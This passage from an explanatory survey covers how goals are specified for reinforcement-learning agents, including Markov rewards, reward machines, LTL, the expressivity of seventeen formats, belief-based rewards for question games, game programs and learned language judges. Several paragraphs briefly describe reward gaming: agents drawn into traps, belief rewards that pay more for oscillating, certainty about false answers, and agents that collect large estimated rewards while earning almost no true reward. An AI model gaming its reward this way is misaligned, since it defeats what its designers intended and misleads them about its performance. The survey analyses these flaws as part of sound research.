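The function tanh turns a value of 0 into 0 and large values into nearly 1, so the robot gets no reward in places it can't return from. This works if task rewards are positive. But if every step has a reward of -1, a trapped robot gets 0 instead, which gives it an incentive to get trapped. Subtracting a penalty would avoid this.

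Skalse and Abate do use subtraction for another goal, which is to avoid states from which the agent could quickly reach danger. The agent estimates how quickly it could reach an unsafe state, using a discount factor of 0.7, and subtracts the result from its reward. If reaching danger ends the run, the penalty is 1 when danger is one step away and about 0.04 when it is ten steps away. They think this could make a robot trained in simulation safer in the real world, because small errors in the simulator might mean that a near miss in simulation becomes an accident in reality.

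They have not implemented or tested the method. They expect it to learn the right values if the agent keeps exploring everywhere, but a robot in a real house may not be able to do that. For example, it may get locked in the cellar before it learns that the door locks.

### What the agent knows

Whether someone has learned enough about knitting depends on the learner, and the wool may look the same before and after. Colas and colleagues interpret embodied question answering, from 2018, as an early use of learning goals in reinforcement learning. The agent receives a question about its surroundings, such as how many chairs are in the kitchen, and explores until it can answer. Rewarding the right answer turns the learning goal into an ordinary condition on the last step. But an agent that guesses could answer a yes-or-no question correctly half the time.

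Some recent methods reward changes in the agent's beliefs, meaning the probabilities of the possible answers given what the agent has observed. The underlying principle is that an observation is worth the information it provides. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) traces this principle to work from 1956 and 1966.

*ECHO* (Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy, 2026) applies it to a game in which a language model identifies a secret number from 1 to 100 by asking about its properties. The main reward for each question is the share of remaining candidates that the answer rules out. Asking "Is it even?" earns 0.5 at the start and 0 if the model repeats the question.

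The same question can receive different rewards depending on the belief, so this reward isn't Markov until the state includes the belief. Nath and colleagues prove that if the answers and rewards depend on the past only through the visible state and the belief, some optimal policy needs only those two things and the number of turns taken. They also construct tasks with d steps in which an agent that uses its belief always succeeds, while one that ignores it succeeds with a probability of at most 2^(1−d), or about 0.2 percent for ten steps. Including the belief makes the state space much larger, since 100 numbers allow about 10^30 different lists of remaining candidates.

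Rewarding each gain in knowledge can also favour slow learning. With 64 candidates, six questions that each halve the list earn a total reward of 3. Ruling out one candidate at a time takes 63 questions but earns about 3.74. *ECHO*'s training method partly offsets this by comparing questions asked on the same turn and adding a bonus for finishing efficiently.

A different formula avoids the problem. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, measure the change in the logarithm of the probability that the agent gives to the right answer. Rises and falls cancel out, so the total depends only on the first and last beliefs. They trained two small language models to play Twenty Questions and tested them on 433 new secret words:

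| Training | Success, 1.7 billion parameters | Success, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Copying example games | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Then rewards for the final result | 16.5% | 24.4% |
| Then rewards for the final result and for beliefs | 24.8% | 33.7% |

DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model without this training, succeeded 14.4 percent of the time. The agent still has to name the word, so the belief reward mainly makes the game easier to learn.

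In training, however, Auzina and colleagues reward only rises in belief, which worked best in their tests. Falls in belief then no longer cancel out the rises. An agent whose belief in the right word goes from 10 to 50 percent, falls back to 10 and returns to 50 earns twice as much belief reward as one that reaches 50 percent and stays there. Penalties for long games and repeated questions reduce this advantage.

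The method also requires the right answer during training. This is inconvenient, but an agent rewarded for certainty alone could do well by becoming certain of something false.

Knitting is harder to fit into this format because it has no list of candidate answers. "Enough" knowledge means the learner would probably succeed if they tried to make a pullover, so this is also a goal about possibility. A designer could estimate the chance of success from practice pieces, add the estimate to the state and give a reward when it passes 90 percent. That would be a Markov reward, but only as accurate as the estimate. If the practice pieces were all scarves, the agent could earn the reward without learning to knit a sleeve.

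## Seventeen goal formats compared

Reward machines add memory, strict priorities rule out trade-offs, and functions of the return can handle risk. If a goal needs all three, it helps to know whether any one of these formats covers the others. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 formats. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, it proves either that the first format can express everything the second can, or that it can't.

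The comparison starts from an environment with finitely many states and actions and no reward. An objective in any of the formats ranks all policies in that environment, with ties allowed. Format A is at least as expressive as format B if, in every environment, A can produce every ranking that B can. One ranking that B can produce and A can't, in one environment, is enough to show that A doesn't meet this definition. Two formats are incomparable if each can produce a ranking that the other can't.

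### From Markov rewards to arbitrary rankings

Formats in the same row of the table below are equally expressive. For each row, the last column lists the rows immediately above it in the order of expressiveness, which can express everything it can and more.

| Formats | How they rank policies | Immediately above |
|---|---|---|
| Policy ordering | the designer ranks all policies directly | none |
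| Score for each policy | any function from policies to numbers | policy ordering |
| Rankings of overall behaviour (3 formats) | any ranking of lists of expected returns, of visit counts, or of probability distributions over runs | policy ordering |
| Scores for overall behaviour (3 formats) | any function from one of those three things to numbers | score for each policy; rankings of overall behaviour |
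| Scores for runs (3 formats) | the average of any score for a run, or of any function of its return or returns | scores for overall behaviour |
| Function of the expected return | any function applied after averaging over runs | scores for overall behaviour |
| Regularised reward | reward plus a term for how the policy spreads its choices | scores for overall behaviour |
| Reward machine | expected discounted return | scores for runs |
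| LTL | probability of satisfying a formula | scores for runs |
| Average reward | average reward per step over an endless run | scores for runs |
| Markov reward | expected discounted return | reward machine; function of the expected return; regularised reward |

The two ways of valuing a balanced job belong in different rows, because valuing balance in every run means scoring individual runs, while valuing balance on average means scoring overall behaviour.

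A function of the expected return can express surprisingly many goals without memory. Suppose the diner who wants variety earns 1 for soup at lunch or pasta at dinner, and −1 for pasta at lunch or soup at dinner. With γ = 0.9, the two varied days have returns of 1.9 and −1.9, and the two repetitive days have returns of 0.1 and −0.1. Taking the absolute value gives both varied days 1.9 and both repetitive days 0.1, which is the ranking that no Markov reward could produce.

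Regularised reward can't produce that ranking, because in a given state its extra term is the same for any fixed choice of dish, whatever the diner does at the other meal. But it can express a different task that rewards alone couldn't, playing rock, paper, scissors at random. The best-known version of regularised reward is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) describes as adding the entropy, or unpredictability, of the policy's choices to the reward. If every move earns a reward of 0, a player who uses the three moves with equal probability gets a bonus of about 1.1 per round, more than any other policy gets. A player who always picks rock gets 0.

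### Goals about visit counts

Skalse and Abate's proof about combining objectives relied on a policy's visit counts, or occupancy measure, which record how often the policy takes each action in each state, with less weight on later steps. A Markov reward gives each count a fixed weight, but a designer can choose other functions of the counts. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) studied goals that minimise a convex, or bowl-shaped, function of the counts. Such goals include matching an expert's visit counts, exploring evenly, and keeping the average of another quantity within a limit.

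Suppose a guard should divide the night evenly between two rooms. The entropy of this division is 0.69 for an even split, 0.56 for a split of 75 to 25, and 0 for staying in one room. No fixed reward makes the even split the single best choice, as in the example of working 30 percent of the time.

Zahavy and colleagues get around this by having a second algorithm reset the rewards after each round of training, based on the visits so far. If the guard has spent 75 percent of the time in the first room, the reward becomes 0.29 there and 1.39 in the other room. (Each reward is minus the logarithm of the room's share of the time, leaving out a constant.) The guard then prefers the less-visited room. Each round is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. If both algorithms learn well enough, the average of the policies approaches the best split, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√K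 after K rounds.

The policy may still switch between rooms from one round to the next, as it did with the Lagrange multiplier. But the designer can average the visit counts across rounds, then divide the count for each action in a state by the total for that state. This gives a single policy with the average behaviour. Reward is therefore enough for these goals, provided it keeps changing between rounds.

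### Never enter the cellar, and faster is better

LTL and Markov rewards are incomparable. To see why, imagine a robot that starts in a hall and can stay there or go down to a cellar, where the door locks behind it for good. The goal is G (NOT cellar), or "never enter the cellar". Each policy enters with some fixed probability per minute:

| Chance of entering each minute | Probability of satisfying the formula | Return with reward 1 per minute spent staying in the hall, γ = 0.9 |
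|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 9.90 |
| 1% | 0 | 9.08 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

A policy with even a tiny chance of entering each minute is certain to enter eventually if it runs forever. The formula therefore ranks the policy that never enters first and ties all the others. No discounted Markov reward can produce this ranking. Discounting makes the distant future almost irrelevant, so a tiny change in the policy changes the return only slightly. If every policy that might enter had the same return, the policy that never enters would have to have that return too.

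Conversely, rewards can express some goals that LTL can't. Suppose a robot can walk slowly, at medium speed or fast, and faster is better. Rewards of −1, 0 and 1 rank the three speeds correctly. An LTL formula can't, because each policy produces just one run and the formula is either true or false of it, so it can only sort the three policies into two groups. For example, "always fast" puts the fast robot first but ties the other two.

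The second example is a more serious limitation when choosing a format. The first depends on Subramani and colleagues requiring a discount factor below 1. Without discounting, a reward of −1 for entering the cellar ranks policies exactly as the formula does, like the penalty for the first missed day of watering. It is also unclear whether people want the formula's ranking, since many who say "never" would still prefer a robot that enters the cellar once in a thousand minutes to one that goes there immediately.

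A reward machine with one state is a Markov reward, so it too can rank the three speeds. This is why Subramani and colleagues find reward machines and LTL incomparable. Shao instead compares which sequences each format can describe, and places reward machines below LTL.

A third standard requires only that the translated goal have the same best policies as the original. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) uses it to study temporal goals such as visiting a petrol station exactly once. A plain average reward can't express this goal, because one visit makes no difference to an average over endless steps. A reward machine can give 1 per step after the first visit and 0 after a second, so that visiting exactly once earns the highest average. The paper proves that this kind of translation works for all ω-regular goals, which include all LTL goals, if the machine has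 access to the actual states and actions.

### Why nobody simply uses the top format

Policy orderings can express every ranking of policies by definition. The formats in the two rows just below can each express some goals that the other can't. A score for each policy can distinguish two policies that differ only in what they would do at a restaurant Bob never visits. A ranking of overall behaviour can't make that distinction, but it can express strict priorities, which a score can't.

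To prove this last point, suppose a driver cares about safety first and pleasure second, and policies can have any level of risk between 0 and 1. For each level of risk, the scores from the dullest to the most pleasant drive cover an interval. The interval for a safer level must lie entirely above the interval for a riskier one, so no two intervals overlap. Every interval contains a fraction, so each level of risk would have its own fraction. That is impossible because there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions.

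Subramani and colleagues suspect, but don't prove, that the most expressive formats are intractable to optimise in general. An arbitrary ranking of policies is hard to optimise because an agent can't infer how good one policy is from the quality of a similar one, and it gets no reward for individual steps to learn from. Writing down the objective can also be impractical. A list of expected returns may need one reward function for every possible transition to express everything that visit counts can. With 100 states and four actions, this would take 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 reward functions.

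The equivalence of the three formats for scoring runs also relies on returns with unlimited digits, which no computer can store. The proof encodes the whole run in a single return, so that a function of that return can give the run any score. For example, if three possible steps earn 0, 1 and 2 and γ is 0.1, a return that starts 1.202 records steps worth 1, 2, 0 and 2. A computer's standard format for decimals keeps only about 16 digits, so it loses the rest of the run.

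Restricted versions can be much easier. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) studies how to maximise concave functions of visit counts, which covers the same kinds of goals as minimising Zahavy's convex functions. Most earlier theory dealt with small environments, but this paper allows for far more states by assuming that the transitions are linear in known features. Apart from an error that depends on the class of policies, halving the permitted error with the paper's more efficient algorithm takes roughly four times as many runs, the same rate as for ordinary rewards.

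Subramani and colleagues also ask whether anyone needs more than a score for each run. If only finitely many runs are possible and a person cares only about their probabilities, any complete and transitive ranking that such scores can't express must violate continuity or independence. Someone who accepts both axioms therefore has no reason to use a format higher in the table. The driver with strict priorities does have a reason, because those priorities violate continuity, and so does the parent who wants to toss a coin, because that preference violates independence.

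### What the order leaves out

Like Skalse and Abate, Subramani and colleagues compare rankings of all policies, partly because a full ranking contains more information than a list of acceptable policies. This makes the comparison sensitive to small differences. A single ranking that no human would ever want can change a format's position, and the order of formats doesn't show how often that happens.

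The measure of expressiveness also applies to one environment at a time. "Always be able to return to the front door" therefore counts as expressible with a Markov reward, even though no single reward works in both houses.

The comparison also assumes that policies have no memory. Suppose two diners each toss a coin to choose between two dishes at lunch. At dinner, one eats the other dish and one eats the same dish again. Both eat each dish at each meal half the time, so their visit counts are identical. A reward machine can tell them apart, but a ranking of visit counts can't, so once policies have memory, such rankings no longer express everything reward machines can. Subramani and colleagues (ICLR 2024) include a second comparison for policies with memory. Their proofs that one format can't express another all still hold there, but many entries are unknown.

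The paper doesn't measure how easily people can write a goal in each format or how well agents learn from it. As a first step, it suggests repeating the comparison with limits on numerical precision, the number of rewards and how irregular a function may be.

### The form of a goal and its meaning

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, David Abel and Mark Ho consider computation as well as expressive power. They borrow from linguistics the distinction between syntax, the form of an expression, and semantics, its meaning. In their account, the meaning of a reward function is the preference over policies that it produces. A reward of 7 therefore has no meaning by itself, and doubling every reward changes the function's form but not its meaning.

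Two forms with much the same meaning can differ in usefulness. Abel and Ho compare "eat out less" with "cook at home more". The second is a better start for planning, because it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid.

Changing a goal's form can also accidentally change its meaning. Suppose a marathon runner earns a point for every minute of improvement over the previous day. Getting ten minutes faster, then ten minutes slower, then ten minutes faster again earns 20 points, although the runner has improved by only ten minutes overall. If the runner also loses a point for every minute of slowdown, the total is 10, so slowing down and recovering earns no extra points.

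Their cheese example concerns combining goals. A rat wants to reach a big yellow cheese and pick up a small blue one, so its best route bends towards the blue cheese. In another situation, it wants the big cheese and a small pink one, and its best route bends the other way. Averaging the two routes sends the rat straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones. If the rat instead combines the goals before planning, it finds a route that collects all three.

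A designer therefore can't always build a new behaviour by blending old ones, even if each was the best for its own goal. The Boolean task algebra avoids this problem by combining the values of final states instead of the routes to them. A ranking by expressive power doesn't show whether a format makes such combinations easy, because that depends on the format's form.

Abel and Ho list 11 goal languages with two columns, one for what the form makes easier and one for what the language can express. Some of the entries are:

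| Goal language | What its form offers | What it can express |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | dynamic programming | the baseline |
| Distributional (predicts the full range of returns) | dynamic programming, better generalisation | same as Markov reward |
| Average reward | dynamic programming | more than Markov reward |
| Strict priorities | no dynamic programming | more than Markov reward |
| Satisficing (anything good enough will do) | unknown | more than Markov reward |
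| Temporal logic | dynamic programming, propositions | more, including time and regular expressions |
| Reward-producing programs | diverse | more, including time and combinations |

The distributional format predicts all possible returns and then averages them. This gives the same preferences as a Markov reward, so the format would add nothing to a ranking by expressive power. But it can help an agent apply what it has learned to new situations, and a second column lets the table include that benefit.

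Abel and Ho call the list non-exhaustive, and the entries "unknown" and "diverse" are theirs. Some of the other entries are debatable. Shakerinava and colleagues found a step-by-step rule for calculating values under one kind of strict priority, so dynamic programming is sometimes possible there. The temporal logic entry, "more than Markov reward", is correct for the reward machines in the work it cites, but LTL itself can't rank the three walking speeds.

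Average reward is more expressive than a discounted Markov reward only in the sense that it can express some goals a Markov reward can't, such as "never enter the cellar". It also misses some goals that a Markov reward can express. Suppose a traveller can take a scenic or a dull road home and then stays there forever. A Markov reward can favour the scenic road by giving a reward of 1 for taking it, but average reward can't favour either road, because the choice doesn't affect the average over endless time.

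## Games people invent, written as programs

The comparison of 17 formats counts every possible ranking of policies, including many that nobody would want. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson and colleagues instead collected goals that people had made up and looked for a format that could express them. They chose reward-producing programs, each of which takes a record of someone's behaviour and returns a score for progress towards the goal.

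### A game for one player

The setting is a three-dimensional simulation of a child's bedroom with balls, blocks, ramps, a bin and ordinary furniture. It comes from *Creativity, Compositionality, and Common Sense in Human Goal Generation* (Davidson, Gureckis and Lake, 2022). Participants explored the room online and then had to invent a single-player game that used only the objects and space in the room and included a scoring system. They described any preparation, the play and the scoring in separate text boxes, and could then play the game and revise it. Those who succeeded took 44 minutes on average.

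The final collection has 98 games and 382 recordings of what people did in the room. In one game, the player throws a ball at a wall and gets a point for catching or touching it afterwards. In another, the player stacks five kinds of block in a fixed order and gets 10 points for each finished stack.

### From a planning language to a game language

Davidson and colleagues translated the games into programs by hand. They first tried the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL problem specifies the end state that a plan should reach and can add preferences, which are other quantities to keep low. But the games contained elements with no clear equivalent in PDDL, so they developed their own language from it, alternating between translating more games and extending the grammar.

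A program in the new language has up to four parts, as in this game by one of the participants:

| Part | What it specifies | In this game |
|---|---|---|
| Setup (optional) | how to prepare the room, and what must stay that way | put a green golf ball near the door and leave it there |
| Preferences | what the player should do | stand next to the golf ball and the door, and throw a dodgeball so that it comes to rest in the bin |
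| Terminal conditions (optional) | when the game ends | the player has thrown the same dodgeball twice, or three different objects |
| Scoring | how to turn successes into points | 10 points for each different object thrown into the bin |

The preference consists of three steps, joined by an operator called "then":

once: the player holds the ball and is next to the golf ball and the door

hold: the player doesn't hold the ball, and the ball is moving

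once: the ball isn't moving and is in the bin

"Once" needs a single state, and "hold" covers every state between its neighbours. The steps must follow each other without a gap. A successful throw could look like this:

| State | Player holds the ball | Ball is moving | Ball is in the bin | Matching step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no | first "once" |
| 2 | no | yes | no | "hold" |
| 3 | no | yes | no | "hold" |
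| 4 | no | no | yes | last "once" |

If the ball came to rest on the floor in state 4, no step would match and the throw wouldn't count. Carrying the ball across the room and dropping it into the bin doesn't count either, because the player has to be next to the door in the last state before letting go. A valid throw also ends with the ball in the bin, so the final state alone isn't enough to tell the two apart.

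A variant called "hold-while" requires something else to happen during a step, such as the ball touching a wall in flight. Another operator, "at-end", tests only the last state. One participant's preference uses it to require that an object be in the top drawer and the drawer be closed, which is almost the same as the goal of putting the block in the drawer. Davidson and colleagues also show how to translate the operators for sequences into LTL, although they found their own syntax more convenient.

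Unlike LTL, the scoring rules can count events and then add, multiply and compare the counts. If a player gets the pink ball into the bin twice and the blue ball once, the operator "count" gives 3, "count-once-per-objects" gives 2, and "count-once" gives 1.

To run the programs, Davidson and colleagues wrote an interpreter, inspired by reward machines, that follows a recording step by step and awards points. But the language can express goals that reward machines with a fixed number of states cannot. For example, a program could give a bonus for throwing a ball onto the bed exactly as often as into the bin, with no limit on the number of throws. This is the same kind of goal as jumping as many times as there were claps.

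Programs can also be much shorter than reward machines. Davidson and colleagues mention Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every space of a supermarket's car park. A program can express this goal as one preference, counted once per space. With 20 spaces, a reward machine would need about a million states to track which ones Wild had used. A learning agent would still need to track the used spaces, so the short program makes the goal easier to write down but not necessarily easier to learn.

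### Common and rare structures

To see how much the games had in common, Davidson and colleagues divided the programs into small structures. Each structure is a temporal operator and its condition, regardless of the objects, so "once, the player holds a block" and "once, the player holds a ball" are the same structure. They found 126 structures. The most common, used 62 times, is the "hold" step of a throw, in which an object moves and the player isn't holding it.

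The five most common structures make up 47.5 percent of all uses, and the top three are enough to describe a simple throw into the bin. Half of the structures (63) appear only once and together make up about 12 percent of uses. One participant, for instance, wanted the player to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk.

Davidson and colleagues interpret the common structures as evidence that people build goals from shared parts, and the rare ones as evidence of creativity. However, each person contributed only one game, so the data can't show whether individuals reuse parts in their own goals. Some of the overlap may also come from the room, where a bin and several balls made throwing an obvious choice. People took physics into account. They stacked blocks but never balls, and someone who chose the large beach ball asked for it to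 land on the bin because it wouldn't fit inside.

### Generating new games

Because these goals are programs, a computer can take them apart and recombine them. Davidson and colleagues built a generator that learns to recognise human-like games, then searches for new ones.

For the first stage, they made 1,024 damaged copies of each human game by replacing a random part with random code that followed the grammar. They described every program by 89 features, such as its length, whether it used everything it defined, and how many of its conditions people had met in the recordings. A program's fitness is a weighted sum of these features, with weights chosen so that human games score higher than damaged ones.

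The search uses an algorithm called MAP-Elites, which keeps a table of 2,000 cells, each for a different mix of ingredients, such as two throwing preferences and no setup. At each step, it alters a stored game or combines it with another one. It keeps the new game if the cell for that mix is empty or holds a game with lower fitness. The search began with random programs, not human games, and filled the whole table after considering about 6.1 million candidates. The same number of random programs filled only 251 cells.

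Knowledge of what is physically possible made a large difference. In 76 percent of the generated games, the recordings contained at least one success at each part of the game. Without the two features that measured this, the share fell to 29 percent.

The human games occupy 47 of the cells. Davidson and colleagues call generated games in those cells "matched" and all others "unmatched". In one matched game, the player has 30 seconds to throw dodgeballs onto the top shelf. In one unmatched game, the player has to throw golf balls into the bin and stack blocks, but loses four points for every golf ball in the bin. The grammar accepts this game too, so a goal that can be stated in the language isn't necessarily one that anyone would want.

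### How 100 people rated the games

Another 100 people each rated nine games, three of each kind, without knowing which was which. After exclusions, there were 892 sets of ratings. The average scores on a five-point scale were:

| Question | Human | Matched | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
| Fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| Fun to watch | 2.39 | 2.31 | 2.02 |
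| Human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |
| Creative | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 |
| Helpful for learning to use the room | 3.00 | 2.99 | 2.84 |
| Difficulty (3 is about right) | 2.58 | 2.66 | 2.68 |

The main analysis allowed for differences between raters and between individual games. It found no significant difference between human and matched games on any question. Unmatched games scored significantly lower than both on the first four questions.

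Davidson and colleagues' data don't establish their claim that the matched games are "indistinguishable" from human ones. The estimated gap in human-likeness between human and matched games is 0.20 on the statistical model's scale, with a standard error of 0.27, so a gap of up to about 0.7 is still plausible. That is half the gap of 1.40 between human and unmatched games. The raters also agreed poorly with each other, with an agreement of 0.15 on human-likeness, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

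The descriptions may also have hidden some differences. GPT-4 turned all the programs into English, including those of the human games, so raters never saw how the inventors had described their own games. This made the comparison fair but may have made the human games sound less human.

The matched games weren't just copies of the human games, since the two games shared more than half of the recordings that fulfilled some part of either in only 7 of 30 pairs. Games with higher fitness got better ratings for being understandable, fun to play and human-like, but worse ratings for creativity. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the fitness score favours typical games, especially simple throwing games.

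### Goals the study left out

The 98 programs don't give a success rate for the format because some games were excluded. Besides duplicates and games that broke the rules, Davidson and colleagues excluded six games as unclear or underspecified and two as too complex. One of these two referred directly to the simulation's controls, and the other described several games or levels at once. They also say they excluded people whose games required too much subjectivity or interpretation.

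The instructions required every game to have a scoring system, which already limited the goals people could choose. Davidson and colleagues reply that any goal can be scored by giving a reward for achieving it. That is true if there is a test for success, but someone who wanted to make the room look cosy would have had to invent such a test or choose a different game.

The language also fits these games partly because Davidson and colleagues kept extending it until it fit them. The final version includes conditions that hardly any game uses, such as whether the player is crouching. A stronger test would be to finalize the language before collecting new games.

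Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the translation probably lost information, and they tried to check it against the recordings. Of the programs' 249 setup conditions and preferences, 226 were met by at least one person. Of the 98 inventors, 86 met at least one part of their own program and 56 met every part. This suggests that most programs describe something close to what people tried to do. But failures are hard to interpret, because the translation may have been wrong or the player may have made a mistake, such as missing the bin. The check also doesn't test the scoring rules.

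Some goals may not fit the format at all. Davidson and colleagues give the example of "I want to do well in school," an abstract goal with no obvious program. They add that listeners can understand the same sentence differently, in which case no single program is the right translation. They suggest using a probability distribution over programs, or programs with random elements.

For the school example, the distribution might give 50 percent probability to a program that counts top marks, 30 percent to one that measures improvement and 20 percent to one that counts finished homework. This works well if the pupil means one of these and the listener is unsure which, because the listener can ask. It works less well if parent, teacher and pupil disagree, because they still have to agree on the weights. A distribution also doesn't help if none of the programs measures what the pupil cares about.

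As with any format that scores one run at a time, a program's average score can't express balance on average, strict priorities, or the rule that a robot must always be able to return to the front door.

### What a goal format should offer

Besides people who specify goals to machines, the 2024 workshop paper by Davidson and Gureckis considers agents that set their own goals. Both need more from a format than a correct ranking of behaviour. Davidson and Gureckis, in *Goals in RL*, the slides for a talk, list four requirements:

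- Abstraction: the format can state general goals, such as "act safely", and refer to general things, such as "any ball".
- Temporal extension: it can state goals that unfold over time.
- Compositionality: it can build new goals from the parts of old ones.
- Grounding: it connects the terms of the goal to what the agent can observe and do.

According to the slides, formats that don't use language make grounding easier but do worse on the other requirements. For example, images are hard to combine into a general property. Reward functions "compose mathematically, not semantically", meaning that adding two rewards doesn't necessarily express the goal of doing both tasks. The Boolean task algebra is an exception, at least under its strict assumptions.

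Programs make it easy to combine goals and to refer to any abstraction the grammar includes, but their weak point is grounding. In the simulated bedroom, the interpreter can look up whether a ball is moving or in the bin. A robot in a real bedroom would have to work this out from camera images, and an error would change its reward even if the program stated the goal perfectly.

### Has anyone trained an agent on these programs?

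Davidson and colleagues describe training agents on richer goals only as future work, and no published agent seems to have learned to play the 98 games. The closest work may be *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025), which trains agents on tasks written as reward machines.

A follow-up study comes closer to learning but still does not involve it. In *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) collected 394 goals for a two-dimensional game in which the player launches a ball, as in *Angry Birds*. One participant's goal gives 10 points for landing in the top bin and 5 for clearing the conveyor belts without touching a portal, but takes away 5 for hitting the portal. A language model drafted a program for each goal, and the researchers checked and corrected it. Participants had also scored at least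 six of their own shots for each goal, so the researchers could check the scoring rules directly, unlike in the bedroom study.

The researchers then computed each goal's score for 36,000 shots, covering 100 levels of power and 360 angles. They used these scores to guess which of two to eight possible goals a person had been pursuing, and the guesses were well above chance. But no agent learned by trial and error. Each run also involves only one decision, so although the program evaluates the whole flight, the player doesn't have to remember anything along the way, and the harder problem of learning a time-extended goal doesn't arise. Participants again had to invent goals that anyone could measure objectively, while Davidson and colleagues note that many everyday goals have subjective or fuzzy criteria for success.

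### Turning a complex goal into a simple rule

A program can be any length, but people have to keep their goals in mind while they act. The game generator doesn't account for this limit, although Davidson and colleagues suggest that compact goals may be easier for people to propose or maintain. *Reward Function Compression Facilitates Goal-Dependent Reinforcement Learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2025) examines how a goal's complexity affects human learning.

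In the experiments, people learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each of six pictures, in blocks of 72 trials. In some blocks, the right key produced "+1" and a wrong one "+0". In the others, people saw two abstract images before each picture, one labelled "goal" and the other "nongoal", and the right key produced the goal image. They also had to press a separate key to "collect" each success, which showed whether they had recognised it.

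The first experiment, with 54 people in the analysis, varied the number of image pairs in a block from one to four. People learned less well from images than from points, even with a single pair, and they did worse as the number of pairs grew. They collected the goal images about as accurately with four pairs as with one, so they could still tell when they had succeeded, but they learned less from those successes.

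The second experiment, with 51 people, kept the number of images the same and changed the rule that defined the goals. Each block had eight figures that varied in shape, colour and fill, and four of them were goals. In "compressible" blocks, one feature was enough to identify the goals, which might be all the filled figures. In "incompressible" blocks, people needed all three features. For example, the goals could be a filled purple square, an empty yellow square, an empty purple triangle and a filled yellow triangle. People learned the keys significantly better in compressible blocks (p = 0.002), although each goal image appeared equally often in both kinds of block.

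Molinaro and Collins explain this with working memory, the limited store people use to keep information in mind. At first, a person has to hold the goal there and compare each outcome with it, which leaves less capacity for learning the keys. If the goals follow a simple rule, the person can move that rule into long-term memory and apply it automatically. Their other experiments support this. Repeating the goal images more often didn't help by itself, and people learned less well when the same image was sometimes the goal and sometimes not. When the goals stayed the same throughout the task, people eventually learned about as well as they did from points.

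The evidence for compression is indirect, because the experiments measured key presses and not the rules in people's heads. People whose collecting slowed less in the harder conditions also tended to lose less accuracy, as the theory predicts, but this is only a correlation. Molinaro and Collins also acknowledge that the goals were simple and came from the experimenters, so goals people set for themselves may work differently.

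The second experiment concerns learning rather than what goal formats can express. The goal in either kind of block is a list of four figures, which any of the formats could state. The two kinds of block differ in how briefly someone can state the goal, and people learned better when a short rule was available.

Molinaro and Collins connect their theory to "value capture", in which people adopt a simple measure in place of the richer values it was meant to represent. For example, a pupil who wants to do well in school might start to care only about the average mark, which leaves out curiosity, effort and much else. The experiments don't test this, because the rule "filled figures are goals" loses no information. It picks out exactly the same four figures as the full list. Molinaro and Collins leave to future work the question of whether a compressed goal that does lose information leads people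 to misjudge new outcomes.

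## Goals in ordinary language and learned judges

"Jump twice", "keep the chance of ruin below one percent" and "do well in school" are all goals that fit into a short English sentence. In the terms of Colas and colleagues, the sentence only encodes the goal, and an achievement function must still determine whether a run has met it. For target positions, one short distance formula covers every target. No such formula covers English sentences, so something such as a trained network, a program or a language model has to judge whether the run met the stated goal. People can express almost any goal this way, but the agent learns to satisfy the judge, which may misinterpret the sentence.

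### Teaching a network what "shake" means

In *Grounding Spatio-Temporal Language with Transformers*, Karch, Teodorescu and colleagues (2021) trained networks to judge events that take time. Their flat simulated world contains a hand and three objects, drawn from 32 types such as dogs, doors and cactuses. A script moved the hand through 56,837 runs of 30 steps each. After each run, a grammar generated every true description of it in an artificial language of 53 words.

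Some of these descriptions depend on what happened earlier. To tell whether the hand shook a bush, a judge has to follow the bush's position over several steps. "Was grasp red chameleon" means that the hand held the chameleon and then let go. "Grasp thing was bottom of table" identifies an object by where it used to be.

The network receives a run and a sentence, and outputs the probability that the sentence is true of the run. Karch and colleagues kept 15 percent of the sentences out of training and tested the networks on them. The F1 score combines how many "true" verdicts are correct with how many true cases the network finds, and 1 is perfect. The best designs averaged:

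| Type of sentence | Example | F1 on unseen sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | grasp red cat | 1.00 |
| Spatial | grasp thing right most | 0.96 |
| Temporal | shake bush | 0.96 |
| Both spatial and temporal | grasp thing was bottom of table | 0.89 |

In a harder test, Karch and colleagues removed whole combinations of words from training. The best networks could still judge "red cat" after training on red things and cats separately. But without any examples of "was grasp", several designs scored close to zero on that phrase, although their training included "was" in other sentences. The researchers suspect that these networks had tied "grasp" directly to objects in the hand and ignored "was". An agent told to pick up the chameleon and release it might then earn its reward without releasing it. Designs that first merged the sentence into a single summary did much better on "was grasp" but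 worse on an unseen "right of".

A judge can therefore score well on average and still get a whole class of goals wrong. Karch and colleagues suggested using their networks as reward functions but did not train an agent with them.

### From English to a reward machine

A language model can instead translate the sentence into a formal goal, so that the judge only has to recognise simple facts. Li and colleagues tested both the translation and the recognition. In their grid world, they trained a network on 5,000 labelled runs of random movement to detect five facts from images, such as "the agent is on a red object". The agent then received no outside rewards. It computed its own by feeding the detected facts into a reward machine.

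The agent always learned to visit a red, a green and a blue triangle in that order. It visited six objects in a required colour order 94 percent of the time. In a robot simulation, it found and lifted a green box, which might be in a closed drawer, in 61 percent of runs. When networks used the same data to predict the rewards of whole tasks, the resulting agents scored zero or less. In the robot simulation, those agents earned almost no true reward despite collecting large rewards by their own estimate.

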